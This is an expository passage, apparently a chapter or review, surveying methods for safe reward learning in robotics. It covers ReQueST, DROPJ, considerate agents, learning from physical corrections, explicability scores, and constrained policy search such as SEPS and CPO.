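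When designers add a learned score to an existing reward, they have to choose its weight $\lambda$, because people's choices determine only the difference between the options' total learned scores. Suppose a customer picks the long delivery route over the short one three times out of four. A model that fits her answers perfectly gives the long route an advantage of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If the existing reward gives the short route an advantage of 3, the robot still takes the short route at $\lambda = 1$ and switches only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.7. The designers can avoid choosing $\lambda$ by turning the learned score into a limit instead. The size of the learned advantage also depends on how consistently she answers, so a mild preference that she expresses every time produces a bigger advantage than a strong one that she sometimes misreports.

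### Why somebody has to see the bad states

A preference model learns from a person's comparisons of clips, usually cut from recordings of the robot acting in the real world. These preferences improve the robot's objective but don't make training safer, because an autonomous car trained this way has to hit a post before anyone can mark the collision as bad.

If a robot happens to stay out of danger during training, its reward model may not learn to recognise danger. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) showed this with a simple navigation task in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. During training, a simulated agent started in one corner of a square, near its goal. A trap lay near the opposite corner, which the agent rarely visited. Reward models trained on the agent's real movements did not recognise any unsafe states. When the researchers started the agent in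 the corner near the trap, it failed 75% of the time.

Their remedy, ReQueST, asks for judgements on imagined behaviour. Engineers first train a simulator on recordings of the environment. A program then searches the simulator for clips that would be informative to label, and a user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The search maximises

$$J(\tau) + \kappa \log p_\phi(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the imagined trajectory $\tau$ would be, $p_\phi(\tau)$ is how likely the simulator considers it, and $\kappa$ sets the price of being unrealistic. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$. One looks for steps on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and another for trajectories unlike those already labelled. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger. The last looks for the highest predicted reward, so that the user can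 catch behaviour that the model wrongly scores as excellent before a robot exploits the mistake.

In the navigation task, ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered one. The right value of $\kappa$ depended on the task. Navigation required $\kappa = 0$, because the search had to place the agent in positions it could not have reached from its starting corner. In a car-racing game, clips that strictly followed the simulator worked best, since people can find unrealistic ones hard to judge.

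These experiments used simulated users who always answered according to the true reward. The method also moves part of the danger to an earlier stage, because Reddy and colleagues trained their simulator on random behaviour, which can enter unsafe states. They point out that engineers can reuse one simulator for many tasks, and that recordings of safe experts could replace the random behaviour.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena in which an agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which even in its best case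 led to more than 900 falls before the agent learned to avoid the edge. All of ReQueST's training falls were contractors' mistakes while recording the exploration. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

The learned reward was not enough on its own. The contractors had drawn their curves based on the distance to the nearest apple, so the best policy under that reward was to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus for making the apple disappear.

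They also say that tasks which go from safe to unsafe almost instantly suit the method badly. Contractors could show the simulator what the edge looked like without falling off it, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor has no near miss to record. Practising with plastic cups might help, if the simulator generalises from them. The method also needs people who can recognise danger and enough people who can perform the task safely, and few could fly a helicopter well enough to supply the recordings.

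### DROPJ: the four steps

Kazantzidis and colleagues published DROPJ, a successor to ReQueST, in July 2026. They argue that ReQueST's search for informative clips is slow and that nothing in its feedback gives safety priority once the robot is deployed. DROPJ replaces the search with a person playing in the simulator, and it collects that person's reasons as well as their choices.

1. **World model.** Engineers train a simulator on recordings that contain no rewards. One network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one, the action and a memory of earlier steps. The recordings need to include some failures, staged cheaply if necessary, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier.
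2. **Play.** A person controls the simulated robot as she would the real one, and deliberately visits unsafe states.
3. **Preferences with justifications.** A program draws random pairs of clips from her play. She states whether each clip is safe, and chooses between them only if both are. The reward model trains on her answers with the cross-entropy loss above.
4. **Planning.** At deployment, the robot generates many random action sequences, runs each through the world model, and adds up the learned reward. It carries out the first few actions of the best sequence and then plans again. This is model predictive control, and it requires no separate policy training.

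The justification changes the label. Under the main settings, the answers translate as follows:

| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Which is better? | Label $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | Not asked | 0 |

With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.75, which corresponds to a difference of 1.1 between the clips' totals. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the safe clip's advantage increases until training ends or the network can't fit the data any better. Safety labels also have more influence early in training. When the clips' totals are equal, the model predicts 0.5, and the slope of the loss is 0.5 for a safety label and 0.25 for an ordinary one.

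Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that such reward models put safe behaviour first. Their proof shows that safety comparisons have the stronger pull during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will act safely. Suppose training ends when the model gives a 0.98 probability that the safe clip is preferred in a typical safety comparison. The safe clip then has a reward advantage of about 3.9, while an ordinary preference is worth 1.1. Because the planner adds up rewards, a plan with four ordinary advantages, worth 4.4 in total, and one unsafe moment scores higher than the safe plan.

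The two-question format also doesn't record severity. If both clips are unsafe, the label is 0.5 whether the car touched the grass briefly or drove on it the whole time.

### What justifications changed

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ in a top-down car-racing game. The game awards 10 points for each new patch of road and deducts 1 for leaving the road, but they used that score only for evaluation. They trained the world model on 600 games, which they played mostly safely but with some deliberate mistakes. A user then played ten 30-second games in the simulator and made 500 comparisons. The researchers evaluated each method's best model over ten drives.

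A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the game's own score drove on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps during training and reached a return of about 2,800. DROPJ and the other simulator-based methods took no unsafe steps in the real game while they learned the reward, not counting the mistakes in the recordings.

The ReQueST search took more than three minutes of computing for each clip, or about four hours for its best model, compared with five minutes of play in the simulator. When the user gave step-by-step labels in both cases, her own clips led to somewhat better driving than the clips from the search, though the evidence for the difference is weak ($p = 0.06$).

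Preferences without reasons improved the car's progress compared with labels for single steps, but had no obvious effect on how often it left the road. Adding the safety questions significantly reduced the share of time the car spent on the grass, compared with preferences that allowed "equal" as an answer ($p = 0.02$) and preferences that did not ($p = 0.004$). The questions raised the average time per comparison only from about 7 seconds to 8.

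The safer car was also slower, braking for bends that the others took at speed. Its return was significantly lower than that of the car trained with plain preferences that allowed "equal" ($p = 0.006$). Kazantzidis and colleagues would choose plain preferences for a race and DROPJ for a city centre. The statistical tests measure variation between drives by one trained model, not between users.

The evidence on that question is thinner. A second person went through all of the DROPJ comparisons, and the car trained on those answers stayed off the grass completely and had a similar return. Where both people gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of the comparisons that involved danger and 23% of the others. But both skipped 172 of the 600 comparisons, often because the simulator had drawn something unrealistic or the case was ambiguous, so the training data underrepresents the cases people find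 hardest to judge.

DROPJ's safety depends heavily on correct answers about unsafe clips, but much less on answers about style when both clips are safe. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ still kept the car almost entirely on the road, because those labels can range only from 0.25 to 0.75. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, DROPJ was somewhat resistant to error rates up to 10% but broke down above 15%.

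### When there are several kinds of danger

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The user named the most serious problem in a pair of clips, and each kind of problem had its own label weight. In tests with potholes but no other cars, lowering the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but drove over more potholes. Lowering the grass weight instead made the car swerve onto the grass to keep its distance from potholes.

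The weights interacted once the other cars were present. Reducing the weight on collisions also led to more pothole strikes, because the other cars pushed the robot's car into potholes. Treating ordinary preferences as weaker than safety judgements no longer helped on every measure, since it lowered the rate of collisions but raised the rates for grass and potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that the ordinary preferences had contained safety information, because people marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle it had not yet hit. Designers who use these weights to set priorities therefore have to test combinations of them, which in a kitchen means involving people in every test.

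DROPJ also depends on the world model both to produce the clips and to plan. It worked surprisingly well with a world model trained on 25 recorded games, but not with one trained on 10. It also worked when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. The reward model had apparently learned to give grey a higher reward than green, which matched the user's wishes only as long as roads were grey and grass was green. All of these tests were in a game, and Kazantzidis and colleagues list a trial on robot hardware as future work.

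### Rewarding the robot for what it leaves to others

A different approach starts from what happens to people after the robot has finished. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the robot's reward for how well others can expect to do in the state it leaves behind. They assume a set $\mathcal V$ of possible value functions. Each $V(s)$ gives the future return that somebody can expect from state $s$, and $P(V)$ is the probability that this function is the right one. The new reward is

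$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal,} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 F(\mathcal V, P, s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the robot's own reward, and a terminal state is one in which its task ends. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weigh the robot's reward against other people's prospects. In the basic version, $F$ is the expected future return, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$.

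Alamdari and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid-based kitchen, where each step lowers the agent's reward by 1. In one scenario, an agent prepares food with peanuts and the next cook has an allergy. An agent with the ordinary reward leaves the mess, so the next cook can't work. A second agent plans as if it will do the next task itself, an approach adapted from work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. It takes one step to clean, which would be enough for itself, but the allergic cook still can't work. The considerate agent takes two steps to disinfect the kitchen. In another scenario, the considerate agent takes one step to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps.

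The agent's success in the peanut scenario depends on knowing about the allergy. In most of these experiments the researchers gave the agent the correct value function, and in one they gave it a few possibilities. Suppose instead that the agent assigns the allergy a probability $q$, that an unusable kitchen lowers the next cook's return by 20, and that $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$ with no discounting. Disinfecting takes one more step than cleaning, which lowers the agent's own return by 1, and it raises the next cook's expected return by $20q$. The agent therefore disinfects only if $q$ exceeds 0.05. At $q = 0.01$ it only cleans, so an allergic person sometimes can't cook in the kitchen afterwards.

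A second version of $F$ uses the worst case, $\min_V V(s')$, over all value functions with positive probability. An agent using this version disinfects no matter how small $q$ is, but neither version protects someone whose needs are missing from $\mathcal V$. A third version replaces $V(s')$ with the lower of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the initial state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for helping them.

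The versions led to different behaviour when six agents took turns with one doll. With the expected return, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it minimised the doll's distance from whoever was farthest away. With the third version, it left the doll where it had been, because moving it would have made one of the six worse off.

Caring more did not always increase the total benefit. In a grid where agents build boxes with shared tools, a small $\alpha_2$ made the first agent return the only key, which let the next agent work and took away little or none of the first agent's reward. At higher values, the first agent carried extra materials for the second and lost more reward than the second gained. This happens because, at $\alpha_2 = 10$ and $\alpha_1 = 1$, the formula makes an agent give up as much as 10 of its own reward to provide 1 for someone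 else. Caring more about one agent can also harm others. In a third grid, an agent that cared strongly about one neighbour's garden gave up 50 of its reward to build a fence around it, and another neighbour then had to take a longer route.

The formula assumes that the others act only after the robot finishes and follow fixed policies, so it doesn't cover a person standing at the counter during the delivery. Because the extra term is added only at the end, a robot that expects a large penalty for the state it will leave behind may also put off finishing indefinitely. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the basic $F$ if every step has a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted, and some policy is certain to finish.

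Comparing people's values is a harder problem, because one person's value function may run to thousands while another's stays below ten. The caring coefficients could correct for this, but the researchers acknowledge that suitable coefficients are hard to determine. Their paper *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) suggests giving more weight to people with the lowest expected returns, or combining a group's values by voting. Both still require the robot to know what each person values.

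### Learning from corrections to a real arm

People who work beside a robot reveal some of their values when they take hold of it to correct it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns such corrections into paired comparisons. The data come from 120 people who supervised a Kinova robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They could stop the arm and show it a different path, and the paper uses 876 of these corrections.

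Each correction provides two kinds of comparison. The first is between the path the person showed and the path the robot had planned from that moment. Wang and Fitzgerald match the two paths at 30 points and treat each pair as a preference for the person's path. The second compares moments before she stepped in. They assume she thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse until she stopped it, so each moment counts as better than the next. A neural network then learns a value function from these pairs, much as it would from clips.

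The comparisons between paths were good at identifying the intended goal of the movement. Matching the paths point by point gave an average error of 0.07, against 0.70 for comparing whole paths, on a measure where 0 is perfect. The comparisons from before the correction were better at forecasting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2. Combining the two kinds of comparison worked well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

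These tests are only indirect evidence that the network learned what people value. The intended goal was part of the task, and training used the true goal as its target. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control the arm, so it is unknown whether using them would reduce corrections. The assumption of steady decline may also fail for a robot that works well until a sudden mistake. The researchers tested a version in which the value rises and then drops, but it did worse on both tests.

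A correction can also have several explanations. Someone who pulls the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person move the laptop instead while the robot repeats the same motion, so that only the laptop can explain the change. They tested this with a cup next to the laptop. None of their models identified the laptop as the relevant object when trained on corrections to the arm, but one did when trained on edits to the scene. Ngui and colleagues produced the corrections and edits themselves, so they did not test whether users would choose informative edits.

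Assistive robots, such as powered exoskeletons, can learn from measurements of the wearer as well as from her choices. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) trains one model to predict how a control setting will affect measured outcomes, such as the wearer's energy use, and another to infer from her comparisons how she values those outcomes. In simulation, the method needed about 413 comparisons to predict choices with 10% error, versus 958 when it picked the settings at random. At two minutes each, 413 comparisons would take a real person nearly 14 hours. About 50 were enough when the test excluded choices between options with nearly equal value to the person.

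Prediction error also rose sharply when the researchers left out an outcome that mattered to the simulated users, but only modestly when they included irrelevant ones. Park and Collins therefore recommend keeping any measurement that plausibly matters to the wearer. They have not yet tested the method on people.

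## Modelling what people expect of the robot and searching within safety limits

Comparisons can show what people expect of a robot as well as what they want from it. To learn what people expect, researchers can ask them which of two clips looks more like what they thought the robot would do. These expectations matter because people who work beside a robot plan around them. Hanni and colleagues warn that when a robot acts unexpectedly, it can cause confusion, poor teamwork and a loss of trust.

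Researchers call behaviour "explicable" when it matches an observer's expectations. Gong and Zhang give the example of a drone in a strong wind that an observer on the ground hasn't noticed. She expects it to fly almost straight, but the wind may make that impossible. The drone could instead fly a curved path, which is more efficient, or a zigzag, which needs more sharp turns but looks more like the flight she expected.

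In this section, the person's process $M_H$ describes the robot as she imagines it, and $\pi_H$ is the policy she expects the robot to follow, not a prediction of her own actions. $M_H$ has the same states, actions and discount factor as the robot's true process, but different dynamics $T_H$ and reward $R_H$.

### Scoring how expected a policy is

Each process gives a probability to every trajectory $\tau$, meaning a whole run of states and actions:

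$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad p_H(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi_H(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\rho$ gives the probability of each starting state. Gong and Zhang define the explicability score as the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = -D_{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_H) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\big[\log p_\pi(\tau) - \log p_H(\tau)\big].$$

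The score is 0 when the two distributions match and negative otherwise. Suppose the person at the counter expects the kitchen robot to take the short route nine times out of ten. A robot that picks a route by coin toss scores −0.51, one that always takes the short route scores −0.11, and one that takes it nine times out of ten scores 0. Gong and Zhang chose this measure because they wanted each trajectory to occur as often as the observer expects. If they had rewarded likely trajectories instead, the robot would always take the short route.

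Writing out the probabilities splits the score into four terms per step:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log T_H + \log \pi_H - \log T - \log \pi\Big].$$

The robot knows its own policy and can estimate $T$ from experience, but $T_H$ and $\pi_H$ exist only in the observer's mind. Gong and Zhang replace these two terms with one surrogate reward, $u_H = \log T_H + \log \pi_H$. They show people pairs of clips, ask which clip is more expected, and fit $u_H$ with the same Bradley–Terry model used to learn a reward from preferences. They prove that only one such function reproduces the observer's distribution exactly. Finding it would require comparing every possible pair, so in practice they normalise the function fitted to the available answers.

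Merging the two terms makes learning much easier, but it loses the reason for a low score. The observer may think the robot would never choose that action, or she may think the action would never have that result. The policy search doesn't need to distinguish these cases, but an engineer who wants to correct the observer's mistake with an explanation needs to know which one applies.

The remaining terms, $-\log T$ and $-\log \pi$, average out to entropies, which reward randomness in the environment and in the policy. Gong and Zhang add everything to the designers' reward:

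$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R + \lambda\,(u_H + \mathcal{H}_T + \mathcal{H}_\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The environment term $\mathcal{H}_T$ draws the robot towards places where its actions have unpredictable results, because differences between its policy and the expected one matter less there. All else equal, a kitchen robot with this objective would favour a wet floor, where it might slip, over a dry one.

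### Ice, sand and sleet

Gong and Zhang tested the method in simulated navigation tasks with artificial observers. In two of these tasks, the observer believes that the robot slips easily on ice and copes well with sand, when in fact it handles ice well. In one task, the robot gets stuck in sand, and the trained robot crossed the ice despite the observer's expectation. In the other, sand only lowers the robot's return, and it took the sandy route as the observer expected. Its average return was 92.4, compared with 93.3 for a robot trained on the task reward alone. They tuned $\lambda$ by hand to between 2.0 and 2.8, so these results show how the method performs with a well-chosen weight.

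They also ran a small study with people, using a simulated car on a motorway where the car ahead suddenly slows. The road is covered in sleet, so braking works badly and the safest response is to change lanes. Of the 14 participants who supplied training data, 12 expected braking to slow the car effectively. A car trained only on people's expectations stayed in its lane and got dangerously close to the car in front. A car trained only on the designers' reward changed lanes at once. The combined method braked first and then changed lanes.

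Eleven new participants rated the combined method highest, an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the car that only braked and 5.0 for the car that changed lanes immediately ($p = 0.037$). The statistical test treated the 33 ratings as independent, but each person gave three, so the exact $p$-value is doubtful.

Participants rated the more dangerous car higher than the one that steered away at once. The combined method avoided a collision because, at the chosen $\lambda$, the designers' reward outweighed the participants' mistaken expectations. The objective does not prevent those expectations from outweighing the reward at a larger $\lambda$.

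### Why weights are hard to set

One remedy is to include a safety cost $C$ in the sum and maximise $R - \omega_1 C + \omega_2 \mathcal{E}$. Hanni and colleagues reject this because the three quantities have different scales, and because a high score for meeting expectations can make up for doing the task badly or not at all.

A robot's behaviour can be very sensitive to the choice of such weights. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. The robot ran the circle and accumulated very large safety costs when the penalty weight was 1, but at a weight of 5 it avoided those costs and never learned to earn any reward.

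In some problems no weight works. Suppose the kitchen has three routes:

| Route | Return | Probability of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.02 |
| Long | 7 | 0 |

If the designers allow a contact probability of at most 0.02, the middle route is the best single choice. With a penalty $\omega$ on contact, the middle route beats the short one only if $\omega$ is above 67 and beats the long one only if $\omega$ is below 50, so a robot that maximises the weighted sum never takes it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for the smooth problem of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $\pi/2$ when $c$ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 when $c$ is above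 1, which is stricter than the limit requires.

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search over penalty weights took seven complete training runs. They also object that weights make a requirement easy to relax without anyone noticing. Raising a safety limit from 0.02 to 0.05 visibly changes the specification, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. They object to weights only for non-negotiable requirements, not for soft preferences.

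Limits have drawbacks too. If the designers require a return of at least 8 and a contact probability of at most 0.01, no policy meets both requirements. The highest average return within that contact limit is 7.6, which the robot gets by choosing the short route at random one time in five and the long route otherwise. A limit on an average also permits strange solutions. With a limit of 0.02, the robot can get an average return of 8.2, more than the middle route gives, by taking the short route 40% of the time and the long route 60%. On the days it takes the short route, the person at the counter faces two and a half times the average risk the limit allows.

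### Turning the weighted sum into limits

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (SEPS) keeps the surrogate reward as the objective and moves everything else into constraints:

$$\max_\pi J_{u_H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \ge d_0, \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

The floor $d_0$ on the task return replaces $\lambda$. An engineer can more easily specify how much return the job needs than how many units of return one unit of explicability is worth. Hanni and colleagues want this floor because limits on harm don't guarantee useful work. A very cautious observer may expect the robot to do almost nothing, while one who is unaware of a danger may expect unsafe behaviour.

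They also drop the two entropy terms, which would need weights of their own. The objective then rewards the robot for the most expected trajectory it can produce rather than for matching the whole distribution. In the kitchen, always taking the short route scores −0.11, and taking it nine times out of ten scores −0.33. The robot becomes more predictable than the observer expects, which is probably harmless here, and it loses the incentive to seek out wet floors.

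The search computes all of these totals under the true dynamics $T$. Her beliefs about dynamics affect only the numbers that $u_H$ assigns, so the problem is an ordinary CMDP with an unusual objective. Hanni and colleagues' earlier planning method lacked this advantage. It went through all the deterministic policies and evaluated each one in both the robot's process and the person's. With four actions in each of 20 states, there are about a trillion such policies.

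### How the search takes a step

SEPS uses constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues designed to keep every policy during training close to its limits. From the current parameters $\theta_n$, the algorithm looks for a small change $x$. It estimates three slopes from trial runs: $g$ for the surrogate return, $b_0$ for the task return and $b_1$ for the safety cost. With one safety cost, the problem is

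$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi_n) + b_0^\top x \ge d_0, \quad J_{C_1}(\pi_n) + b_1^\top x \le d_1, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The last condition defines a trust region. $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the robot's choice of actions, and $\delta$ limits that alteration, because estimates from the old policy become unreliable for a very different one. When the trust region limits the step, the solution is

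$$x = \frac{1}{\eta} H^{-1}\big(g + \nu_0 b_0 - \nu_1 b_1\big),$$

where $\eta$, $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ are multipliers for the trust region, the return floor and the safety limit. The bracket is a weighted sum, but the algorithm recalculates its weights at every step from the limits. A multiplier is zero when its limit does not affect the step, which leaves four cases for two limits.

Suppose a policy has three adjustable settings: how close the robot passes to the person, how slowly it moves and how upright it holds the cup. The person expects more of all three, by equal amounts. Passing closer raises the safety cost, moving more slowly lowers the task return, and holding the cup more upright affects neither. Let $H$ be the identity matrix, and let the longest allowed step be 1.

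| Closeness may rise by | Slowness may rise by | Limits that affect the step | Step (closeness, slowness, uprightness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Neither | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 1 | Safety | 0.20, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Return | 0.69, 0.20, 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Both | 0.20, 0.60, 0.77 |

In the last row, an increase of 0.58 in slowness would have satisfied the return floor. Restricting closeness makes the other settings rise more, and slowness then reaches its own limit. The algorithm therefore has to handle both limits together. Achiam and colleagues had worked out a direct formula for one constraint, and Hanni and colleagues derive one for two. They also tried a general-purpose solver, but it did not finish in a reasonable time. The number of cases doubles with each added constraint, so five constraints would produce 32 cases.

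Because the slopes are estimates, a step can land on a policy that breaks a limit. If so, the algorithm temporarily ignores $u_H$ and only reduces the violation. For a broken safety limit, the recovery step is

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b_1^\top H^{-1} b_1}}\; H^{-1} b_1,$$

the steepest reduction in cost that the trust region allows. For a broken return floor, the step raises the return instead. If the policy breaks both limits, SEPS combines the two corrections, which partly cancel out if the changes that would raise the return also raise the cost. Engineers can also repair one limit at a time.

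Achiam and colleagues prove that after a normal step

$$J_{C_1}(\pi_{n+1}) \le d_1 + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected difference, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action makes to future cost. The bound can be very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows an excess of 140, although a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of only 100. The practical results were much better than that. In their simulations, the cost settled close to its limit, while a standard method that adjusts its penalty weight gradually often overshot or undershot. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that ordinary trust regions can still make the policy oscillate around a limit, and builds the trust region entirely inside the safe set to reduce this.

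### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Hanni and colleagues ran SEPS eight times on each of two simulated tasks. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The imagined user doesn't know about the hazards, but she thinks some boxes on the floor are fragile and expects the robot to avoid them. A robot trained only on the task reward pushed a box aside to take the shortest path. Robots trained on the user's expectations, or on a weighted sum of expectations and task reward, avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards, while robots trained with SEPS avoided both.

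The other three methods had no safety constraint, so their violations are unsurprising. SEPS also outperformed the task-trained robot on task reward and the expectation-trained robot on expectation score. Adding a constraint cannot raise the best achievable value of either measure, so SEPS must have scored higher because its algorithm trained better.

PointButton is a better test of the formulation, because every version had the same kind of safety limit. The robot must reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and the user expects it to press two buttons on the way. Pressing them earns reward, but straying from the goal loses some. Hanni and colleagues set the return floor at $d_0 = 0$ and the cost limit at $d_1 = 2.5$. SEPS pressed only the nearer button, which limited the reward lost to the detour. Without the return floor, the robot pressed both buttons and did poorly on its task.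 A version that replaced the floor with a weighted sum pressed the nearer button but wandered unpredictably and scored badly on the task. All three avoided the obstacles in the example runs, although a limit of 2.5 permits some collisions on average.

The researchers then used a UR5 robot arm to help set a table. Its task was to put a cup anywhere on the table, but the user expected the cup near him. An empty plastic bottle, standing in for a glass, was in the way. When the arm followed the user's expectation alone, it tipped the bottle over. With a safety limit and a weighted sum, it picked the bottle up, moved it away and delivered the cup. With SEPS, it pushed the bottle gently aside and put the cup near the user, which took fewer movements. The experiment shows that the formulation can handle task planning, but it provides little evidence about learning continuous motion safely on a real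 arm, because the objects had preset positions and the problem had a small set of discrete states.

In all of these experiments, Hanni and colleagues assumed that $u_H$ was already available instead of learning it from users. They left a study with human subjects for future work, so they did not test whether people would find the resulting behaviour more expected. The closest evidence is the sleet study, in which 11 people rated an earlier method that had no safety limits.

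The safety guarantee also covers only the average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds $\ell$. If $\mu$ is the mean cost, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\varepsilon$ the allowed probability, their condition is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le \ell.$$

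Suppose the designers want at most 5% of runs to exceed a cost of 2.5, and the standard deviation is 0.3. The mean then has to be below about 1.2, less than half of what the average limit allows. This condition is stricter than necessary for most cost distributions because it has to work for every distribution with that mean and variance, so it rules out some policies that are safe enough. When one step can't bring the policy within a limit, the algorithm lowers the mean cost to an acceptable level before addressing the variance condition. In three benchmark environments, it was the only method tested that reliably kept to the probability limit during training, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

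### What a wrong expectation model can and cannot break

SEPS puts the human model in the objective and measures costs under the robot's own dynamics, so a wrong $u_H$ cannot change the limits $d_0$ and $d_i$. It can still push the robot's behaviour to those limits. If the observer expects something risky, a task-trained robot that normally incurs a cost of 0.5 may incur 2.5 under SEPS, because the search will accept any cost within the limit for a higher score. The search will also let the task return fall to $d_0$. Designers who set a generous cost limit because the robot rarely came near it should therefore tighten it before adding a model of expectations. The protection also depends on accurate cost estimates, and a wrong prediction of people's movements would make those estimates inaccurate.

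Safety limits don't protect people from harms that no cost function measures. If the person at the counter has come to expect the fast approach that frightens her, $u_H$ even rewards it. A cost for fear would solve this if someone could write one. SNU RLLAB's *Our paper on safe imitation learning is accepted* (2026) calls an accurate safety cost about as hard to design as a reward, and describes a method that estimates both. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train a policy directly on people's preferences and safety judgements, without a separate cost model. Both approaches can cover harms that designers forgot, but the safety limit then depends on human data, and errors in that data can shift it.

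### When the mistaken person writes the reward

SEPS treats the task reward as correct and confines the user's false beliefs to $u_H$. But the user often writes the reward herself, so her false beliefs can affect it too. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. The supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches. She writes a reward that, in her model, makes the robot press the correct switch. The robot maximises this reward and ends up in the unsafe state. A return floor would make this worse by requiring the robot to do well on the mistaken reward.

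A better method of inferring her reward would not help, because any reward she would accept makes the wrong switch look best in her model, and any reward that works in reality looks wrong to her. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no single reward that satisfies the person's expectations in both models. Gong and Zhang found that when a robot learns from ratings instead, such false beliefs can even make the inferred preferences the opposite of the real ones.

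The outcome she wants is the same in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan represent her expectations as limits on how often the robot visits certain states, such as "never" for a forbidden state and "at least sometimes" for a goal. Their algorithm uses her reward to find the policies that would be optimal if her beliefs were true. It treats states that none of these policies visit as possibly forbidden and states that all of them visit as possible goals. It then searches for a policy that meets all of these possible requirements under the robot's real dynamics. If there is none, it queries her about the states that cause the conflict and repeats the search with her answers.

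They tested it on five kinds of grid world with simulated users. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 on a small grid to about 14 on a grid of 121 squares, and problems in the slowest set took under four minutes each on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about a single true reward, produced policies that broke about one to six expectations on average.

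The algorithm received the user's beliefs about the robot as an input, and the simulated users answered every question correctly. In this method, the human model determines the constraints. If the model wrongly includes a route through a forbidden state among the policies the user would consider optimal, the algorithm removes that state from the list and never asks her about it.

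## Modelling when a person would stop the robot

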